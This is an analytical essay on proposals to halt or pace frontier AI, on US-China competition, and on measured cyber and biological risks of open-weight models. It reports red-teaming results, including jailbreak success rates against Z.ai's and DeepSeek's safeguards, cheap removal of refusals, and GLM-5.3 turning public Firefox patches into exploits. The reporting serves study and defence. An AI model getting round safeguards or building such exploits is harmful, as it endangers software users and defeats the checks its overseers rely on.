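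Supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing both see loss of control as a danger that grows with capability, fear the research feedback loop, and want outsiders to check what companies do.

They disagree most about time, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, he does not want to lose the benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. Sanders and Casar put little trust in such promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement of their bill from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists similar promises from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and accuses all three of racing ahead regardless.

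The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, doubts that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. MIRI would halt for longer, possibly for decades. It thinks that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. One condition it suggests for lifting the halt is that alignment researchers have had a record of success over several years.

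Pacing is also less strict than MIRI's halt. It lets a model that passes its checks go ahead, so the frontier keeps rising and public models keep following it, only later. The halt would hold both roughly where they are.

MIRI would also restrict research, though its staff call this "normally a bad idea". They fear both the steady fall in the compute that a given capability needs and sudden advances that come with little warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut that compute about sevenfold, or roughly two years' progress at once. Somebody might also find a completely different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips. MIRI's staff think limits on research are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, and inspectors could interview them. Amodei's speed limit, by contrast, applies only to what a company's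 newest model may do for a few weeks or months, and does not restrict human researchers.

Whether research can be allowed to continue depends largely on how long the limit lasts. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI assumes, two years of unrestricted research would cut the compute needed for a given capability ninefold, which a government could offset by lowering its threshold. Ten years would cut it about 59,000-fold. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today could then be trained in under 20 minutes on the 16 chips that MIRI would let anyone keep. The trend may well not last that long, but a halt lasting decades that left research unrestricted would rely on the trend ending.

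## The case that restraint gives up a lead that is needed

Supporters of a halt and supporters of pacing argue mainly about how dangerous the next models will be. Others worry more that a country or company that holds back will lose its lead and let someone worse build those models first. They give two reasons for keeping the lead.

One reason to keep a lead is defence. If American companies stopped advancing and Chinese developers went on publishing weights, attackers could eventually download a model as good as anything defenders could buy. Defenders who get a stronger model first can use it before attackers have one as good. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on AI competition between the United States and China, reports that the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. How far defenders need better models than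 attackers is disputed.

The other reason is rivalry between states, which matters more to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published the paper in May 2026, four months before its chief executive, Amodei, called for pacing. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how much they can do. Anthropic fears that powerful AI could remove this limit and shift the military balance. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview before an American one, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

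In the first scenario, Washington has tightened its controls on chip exports and made it hard for Chinese companies to distil American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China has nothing comparable to that year's best models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has left the gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing makes up for that by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

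Which scenario comes true depends mostly on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects China's Huawei to produce 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Chinese companies still stay close behind by smuggling in American chips, using them in data centres outside China (which American export law did not then cover) and distilling American models. Anthropic wants the US government to close these routes and to promote American AI abroad.

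Anthropic also thinks a large lead makes safety easier, because in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It offers some evidence that Chinese companies take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But this evidence does not show that a longer lead would make American companies more careful, because they would still be racing against one another even with a two-year lead over China.

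### What Amodei fears most

In July, Anthropic was the most prominent company that had not signed an industry letter defending open-weight models. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei replied in a statement on Anthropic's website.

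His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people far more severely. He thinks it makes no difference whether the weights are public, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret for the army and security ministry.

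Amodei's second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the AI itself will have serious alignment problems. Open weights may add to these risks, but he thinks a ban on their use by American businesses would achieve nothing, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Amodei therefore asks Washington for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls would in effect limit training only in China. Amodei considers them the most direct way to prevent a Chinese lead, and expects them to reduce misuse too, because they hold back the training of models that American law can't reach. The tests would work only if China also took part, which he thinks possible because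 China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

The argument from defence looks weakest in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving defenders a better model a few months early would do little good, and stopping the capability from spreading would be more useful.

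### Restraint by one side and restraint by all

Less than seven weeks after this statement, Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier. This did not contradict the statement, because he still rejects unilateral restraint while China carries on. He supports mutual restraint, in which everyone who could reach the frontier slows down. He wants companies in democracies to slow down together, and then China as well, while chip controls keep China behind. He promises that this would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

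Suppose American models are six months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the United States slows to half speed for a year and China doesn't, the lead disappears. If both slow to half speed, the lead remains, and China needs twelve months instead of six to reach the current American level.

A cap just above today's frontier would let Chinese companies catch up. Mutual restraint therefore preserves a lead only if it slows both sides equally, or if something else slows the country that is behind. Amodei relies on chip controls to hold China back, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's second essay backs three bills to tighten them.

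### What pacing would cost the leader

In May, Anthropic estimated the American lead at several months or more. Amodei hopes that slowing down will provide an extra year or two. If the United States slowed down alone for that long, it could lose the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to secure by 2028, and its current lead is much smaller.

The measures Amodei has proposed would give up less of the lead, but they would also gain less time. Lifland modelled Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model for AI research, assuming that it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In his model, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day experiment would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively.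 These are medians of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, the wait Amodei wants the law to require would use up a good part of today's lead unless China slowed down too, while Anthropic's experiment would barely reduce it.

If the United States slowed down, China might slow down too, even without an agreement. The AI Futures Project points out in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. The newsletter essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down alone, since it needs China's agreement only if China might otherwise overtake it. The United States could probably slow down alone for a few months, but a unilateral halt of several years would be riskier, because a country with fewer chips can still pass one that has stopped training.

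Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States' few months' lead over China in research matters less than its lead in computing power, which is about nine to one. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below full speed while companies go on deploying AI. If China had one unit of computing power and put half of it into research, the United States could match that half unit and still have eight and a half of its nine units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces. That would be 17 times what China had left. Parrack also estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, that might make its research about 1.9 times as fast, because extra computing power speeds up research less than proportionally.

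These figures depend on chip controls holding. The lead also depends on security, because China could erase much of it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets. Parrack thinks American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state, and that one benefit of pacing is giving them time to do so.

So Amodei's two positions can support each other, at least for a short slowdown. Chip controls give the United States a margin, and pacing uses some of it for safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". Whether a lead of any realistic size would be decisive is a separate question. Bauschard also asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, anyone should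 assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei shares that worry, which is why he wants to slow down.

### The view from China

Amodei's plan for global pacing needs China's agreement, and Beijing rejected his essay within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The commerce ministry saw further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026).

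An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of using safety as cover. It conceded that his essay might look like a rational statement about risk, but called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). A commentary in Beijing Daily said the proposal seemed to be a call for "anti-involution", a Chinese term for ending ruinous competition within an industry, but argued that it had really unmasked some people in American technology.

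Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay and quoted his hope that chip controls and related measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Chinese open models are challenging Anthropic on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that such warnings can be profitable. If people believe that AI will decide the fate of nations, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

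Some people inside Chinese AI companies also distrust the leading American ones. In a blog post that Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu imagines a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else has only weak models. He wants developers to supply frontier AI to everyone, openly and cheaply, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do so. Liu expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year. He keeps going because he thinks other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped.

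The Chinese critics are right that Amodei wants to contain China's AI, since he says so openly. The evidence for a commercial motive is mixed. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Karpf notes, and chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors. But Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which he admits would have shielded American AI companies from competition. Even a self-interested warning can be correct, and some Chinese officials share the concern. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for China to speed up work on a system for managing AI security risks (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

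Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would want to know what cooperation on safety looks like while Washington restricts its access to computing power. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predict that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a deal that binds both sides. The threat can work only if the United States is willing to give something up in return. Amodei wants to negotiate while "holding the line on export controls", so he is asking China to slow down and stay behind. The lead he considers necessary for safe restraint is also China's main reason to refuse. The two sides might still agree if each came to fear an AI that neither could control, but they would have to settle how much of its lead the United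 States keeps.

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think Beijing's refusal probably reflects current geopolitics and could change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In September, President Trump wasn't interested either. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it wouldn't limit anyone's training.

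## What attackers can already do with open-weight models

Neither a hotline nor a much stricter deal between Washington and Beijing would take public models out of circulation, so under any training limit people could still do whatever they can do with today's weights. Since the summer, several testers have measured how useful those weights are to hackers. For biological weapons, they have mostly measured what the models know, which is a poorer guide to the danger.

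### GLM-5.3 and its two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The company said the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. But the company conceded that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

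Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks during post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai wanted the model to be better at finding flaws, and that it also got better at exploiting them, which went beyond that aim. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to make software do something its owner doesn't want, such as handing over files. Z.ai's own page for the model lists scores for both skills. Claude Mythos 5 in the table is a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic supplies to vetted organisations without the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

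| Test | GLM-5.2 (June) | GLM-5.3 (August) | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: progress towards a full exploit | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in 2 hours, out of 869 | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: the same in 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

The public model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Extra time did not help it catch up, because tripling the hours raised its total on ExploitGym by about a quarter and the totals of the two closed models by more than a third.

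Z.ai was testing its own product, but independent results agree with its table where the two overlap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the older model scores 21% on ExploitBench, three points below Z.ai's figure. CAISI and Z.ai both measured 32% for Kimi K3.

Anthropic ran its own comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, the two succeeded 4% and 6% of the time, and GLM-5.2 never did. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants safety tests for open models, so it has reasons to stress the danger, but its finding fits the other figures. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, close to what Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3.

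A real intrusion takes more than one exploit. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks with several stages each, and the model completed three of them at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

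Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past the safeguards that Z.ai had spent two weeks strengthening, and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. People who download the weights can also remove the refusals altogether, which Vonk says costs about $1,200.

### Six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each

In October, Epoch AI tried the model on software then in use. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so the code of a security fix often appears before users receive it. During that interval, known as the patch gap, anyone who can work out what the fix repairs knows of a weakness in the browser that users are still running. Few attackers used to have the time and expertise to do this.

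*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with little money. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and only the information that was public on the day that version came out. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model also had a few simple tools and worked without help after one opening instruction. It had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

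It succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. An attacker could use such a page to steal a visitor's saved passwords or the cookies that keep them logged in, and then pose as the visitor on some online services. Firefox has about 200 million users.

The researchers told the model that the task was a security exercise, but otherwise acted as a real attacker would. No provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's own, stopped them.

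The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. It spent a similar amount on Google Chrome and got no working attack. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger public model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due a few days later and whose early scores suggested it might be better at this kind of work.

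The attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch reported it, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, but Mozilla can still block a particular use of it. An agreement on training would not affect that kind of fix.

### Attacks by real criminals and states

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned in August that public models with nearly the best hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". It is hard to tell whether they have done so. The same month, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An agent is a model plus its scaffolding, and the scaffolding can be open source even if the model is closed. The case shows that attackers automate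 their work with freely available tools, but it does not establish that they used an open-weight model.

Some of the best-documented attacks used closed models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* refers to two that Anthropic uncovered among Claude users, including an espionage campaign in which AI did much of the work. Anthropic could describe these attacks because they ran through its own service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Beijing organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot trace an incident back to anyone. A count of confirmed cases will therefore be too low for open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

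Saxe expects the largest effect to come from combining tasks. Cybercriminals specialize, with some selling access to hacked networks, others selling tools, and others moving the money. He argues that no single task is the main bottleneck, but that agents criminals run privately could help with many tasks at once. If he is right, the Firefox test covers only one part of the work. It involved building the page, but not luring anyone to it or turning stolen passwords into cash.

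### What the largest models still demand of their users

Tse and colleagues think the largest open-weight models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Z.ai has an interest in that conclusion, but these models do need a lot of hardware. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the format CAISI used to run its equally large predecessor, they fill about 750 gigabytes, more than five Nvidia H200 chips can hold. Kimi K3.1 Pro is four times as large.

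An attacker doesn't have to own chips to use an open-weight model. Epoch bought its access to GLM-5.3 from companies that host the model, and at Z.ai's launch price a million tokens of output (very roughly 750,000 words) cost $4.40. Hosting companies could watch for abuse as the makers of closed models do, but none interfered with Epoch's test. Attackers who worry about being watched can rent chips and run the model themselves, which costs more and takes more skill.

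Attackers need less hardware to run smaller models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights. In jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, a software developer argues that anyone with a bit of savings can now run it day and night and attack systems with almost no human involvement. The claim about attacks goes further than the test results above, which are for the full model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. If that also holds for hacking, a home computer could run a model that hacks about as well as GLM-5.3 during 2027.

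An attacker's skill is harder to measure than memory. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) criticises developers for rarely specifying which attacker they have in mind when they test a model. He recommends that they state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Epoch's test mixed different levels of these resources, because the simulated attacker had little skill and $1,000 to spend, but researchers with a far larger budget had done the preparatory work.

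Once somebody has done the difficult part, others can copy it. Tse and colleagues point out that a single person who strips out a model's safeguards and posts the result gives everyone an unrestricted model. The same applies to scaffolding for attacks. The limits that skill and hardware now place on attackers will therefore probably weaken even if nobody trains another model, and even the strictest treaty on training would do little to preserve them.

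### Biology: knowledge scores and real help

Some evaluations of biological misuse test a model's knowledge with difficult questions, and others measure how often it is willing to answer dangerous ones. The most important evidence is uplift, which is how much further people get with a model than with textbooks and a search engine. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants, preferably in a laboratory.

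Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. According to Zhang's account, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, then OpenAI's strong closed model, on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually pick up at the bench. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities to what was already public. The addition was probably small, because open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same.

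Near-expert scores on such questions are worrying, but they come from written answers. A person following a model's advice still has to get materials, notice when something has gone wrong and repeat the work until it succeeds. The scores don't measure how many people would fail at those steps, with or without a model's help.

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 tested how willing the model was to answer sensitive biological questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded compliance and detail and did not check accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer would count as dangerous. But CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place and calls its results a lower bound.

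There is also indirect evidence that open-weight models might help novices make biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new closed models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this, according to Bengio and colleagues. CAISI judges the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December of that year. If ability in biology keeps pace with general ability, people can now download a model of roughly the kind those companies thought they had to guard. However, the companies had not found that their models would help novices, and their inability to rule it out may be due as much to the tests as to the models. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it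 is safe".

### What a further step would add

The evidence is fairly clear about which hacking abilities can no longer be withdrawn. Anyone with modest funds can use open-weight models to find software flaws about as well as the best closed models of August 2026 could. With more preparation, they can turn published fixes into working attacks on at least one major browser and sometimes carry an intrusion through several stages.

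Stronger models would mainly make attacks more reliable and put harder targets within reach. American and British government testers found in July that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program under attack in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might therefore exceed the threat. By the end of September, Anthropic had counted 50 complete exploits by GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark. The two tests were set up differently, but within about two months the July result had lost most of its value as reassurance about public models.

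Attacks on closed-source software are another likely step. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security fixes for the core of Windows without the source code, and the model turned eight of them into attacks that took full control of the machine. Epoch has not tried this with an open-weight model. Since GLM-5.3 comes close to Mythos Preview on other tests, it may already manage some of these attacks, and a slightly better model probably would. Much commercial software is closed-source, so attackers would have many more possible targets.

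Closed models can already do these things. At the lag Barry measured for hacking, public models would catch up by about the middle of 2027, even under a limit that forbade only training beyond today's frontier. A cap as low as MIRI's might prevent that, but mostly through its rule on post-training, since Z.ai got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without a new base model. Progress can also be abrupt. AISI says that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

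Nobody yet knows whether public models already give novices real help with biological attacks or whether that would take a stronger model. If public models already do, a training limit comes too late to remove that help, and governments would have to rely on measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. If it would take a stronger model, biology may be the kind of misuse for which a training limit still matters most, because the harm could be so large and defences take years to build. Models' scores on knowledge tests can't settle the question. A supervised trial comparing novices who do harmless laboratory work with an unrestricted public model to novices who have only the internet would provide much better evidence.

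## Whether defenders need stronger models than attackers have

People who repair software use AI as much as people who break into it, so a limit on frontier training would hold back both. Frontier companies try to give defenders the stronger models first. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the aim as getting frontier models to trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale. If defenders find and fix a flaw before public models catch up, attackers can't use it. A halt to frontier training would end this head start. The best evidence of how much the head start helps defenders comes from Firefox.

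### What stronger models found in Firefox

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers set Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unknown flaws in Firefox. The model found a serious one after twenty minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and reported it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks it found 22 security flaws. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

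The researchers then asked the same model to turn these flaws into attacks. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and the model succeeded with only two flaws. Those attacks worked only in a test browser without its sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Finding a flaw cost roughly a tenth as much as exploiting one. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage but doubted it would last long. Less than six months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits.

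Mozilla built its own scaffolding around Opus 4.6. It pointed the model at one file at a time, told it the file contained a bug, and had it write a test to prove it, which weeded out most false alarms. When Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview, Mozilla only had to swap the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports 271 flaws that the new model found and Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. One flaw the project found was 20 years old. In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

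The jump from 22 flaws to 271 overstates the model's effect, because Mozilla had also improved its methods and looked in more places. But Mozilla says each better model improved the whole process. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* (2026). Some may have been in code written since the spring, but the clean-up with Mythos Preview clearly left serious flaws in Firefox, and an attacker who had GPT-6 Cyber first could have used them.

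### Programmes for vetted defenders

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could check important software before similar models became common. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

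By October, Anthropic put the total at at least 129,000 confirmed flaws for April to July alone, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. Outsiders can't check most of it because companies keep flaws secret until they have fixed them.

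OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its most permissive tier offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard model, mostly because the standard model refused them. On another OpenAI test, which scored how well a model finds and reports flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the standard model. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the previous version as "primarily trained to be more permissive".

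Anthropic's tiers work similarly. Its safeguards stop ordinary customers of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt on each of 50 simulated attack tasks. They don't block customers in the "Red Team Access" tier, for whom the model completes 34 of the tasks, as many as it does without safeguards.

A good part of what these programmes give defenders is permission to make requests that a model would otherwise refuse. Attackers get the same thing by removing the refusals from a public model. A limit on training wouldn't stop companies from giving vetted defenders this permission on existing models, so this part of the defenders' advantage doesn't depend on training a stronger model.

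The rest of the advantage does come from model strength, and GPT-6 Cyber seems to be a real advance. It built exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenAI has released it to only a few approved customers (Shao 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*), for fear of what others would do with it.

These head starts have been short. A month after Glasswing began, testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. About three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which comes close to this class. The first Glasswing partners had a head start of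 roughly five months over that release.

### Fixing takes longer than finding

Five months is plenty of time to find flaws but has not been enough to fix them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. These are the counts on 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
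| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one reported flaw in eight. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious ones, about one in seven. Anthropic explained then that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some fixes, but it admitted it was adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

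*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts only the 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. That number rose by 15 between early September and early November, while the models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws. Anthropic has also begun sending maintainers reports that no person has checked, and the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 it published. Some of the unpatched flaws on the dashboard may therefore not be real.

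VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic, and treats this as a sign that the danger is exaggerated. The low number could equally mean that the programme works, because a flaw that maintainers fix before attackers notice it never shows up in a count of attacks. The count also covers the months before GLM-5.3 made it much cheaper for attackers to use published flaws.

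A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. A post on jyn.dev calls installation the hardest part, since critical systems often need someone on site or a staged update that avoids downtime, and a fixed Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid "running Windows Server 2012". Publishing a fix can even help attackers before people install it. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Mozilla's fixes into working attacks. If a stronger model finds more flaws, maintainers have to publish more fixes that attackers can use this way.

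Stronger models can help with this work too. Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check code before release. But companies fixing their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. The Hacker News warns that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to review them. Defenders are also being offered help that doesn't depend on training another model. Anthropic has since put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW (2026), and OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services.

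### Whether an equal model is enough

Defenders have some advantages over attackers who use the same model. They have the source code even when the public doesn't, and they can check a program before anyone else sees it. They only have to find a flaw, while an attacker also has to exploit it, usually in combination with other flaws. Mozilla, for example, assumes a bug is dangerous and fixes it without building an exploit to check.

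Good design also works against models of any strength, at least for a while. In recent years security researchers reported several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with objects that the browser's most privileged part relied on. Mozilla then blocked changes to those objects by default. It later found many attempts to escape that way in the logs of its AI searches, and all the attempts had failed.

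On the other hand, defenders have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only a few. If a much stronger model became public, both sides would start searching for flaws at the same time, and attackers could strike while defenders were still writing patches. Defenders therefore benefit from having the model earlier, even if attackers later get one just as good. The lead they need depends on how long it takes to find flaws, fix them and install the patches. For a browser with a large paid team and automatic updates, that can take weeks. Open-source projects run by volunteers may need many months. Some power stations and hospitals will not have finished patching after several years, and no realistic lead would be long enough for them.

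### What a training limit would do to software defence

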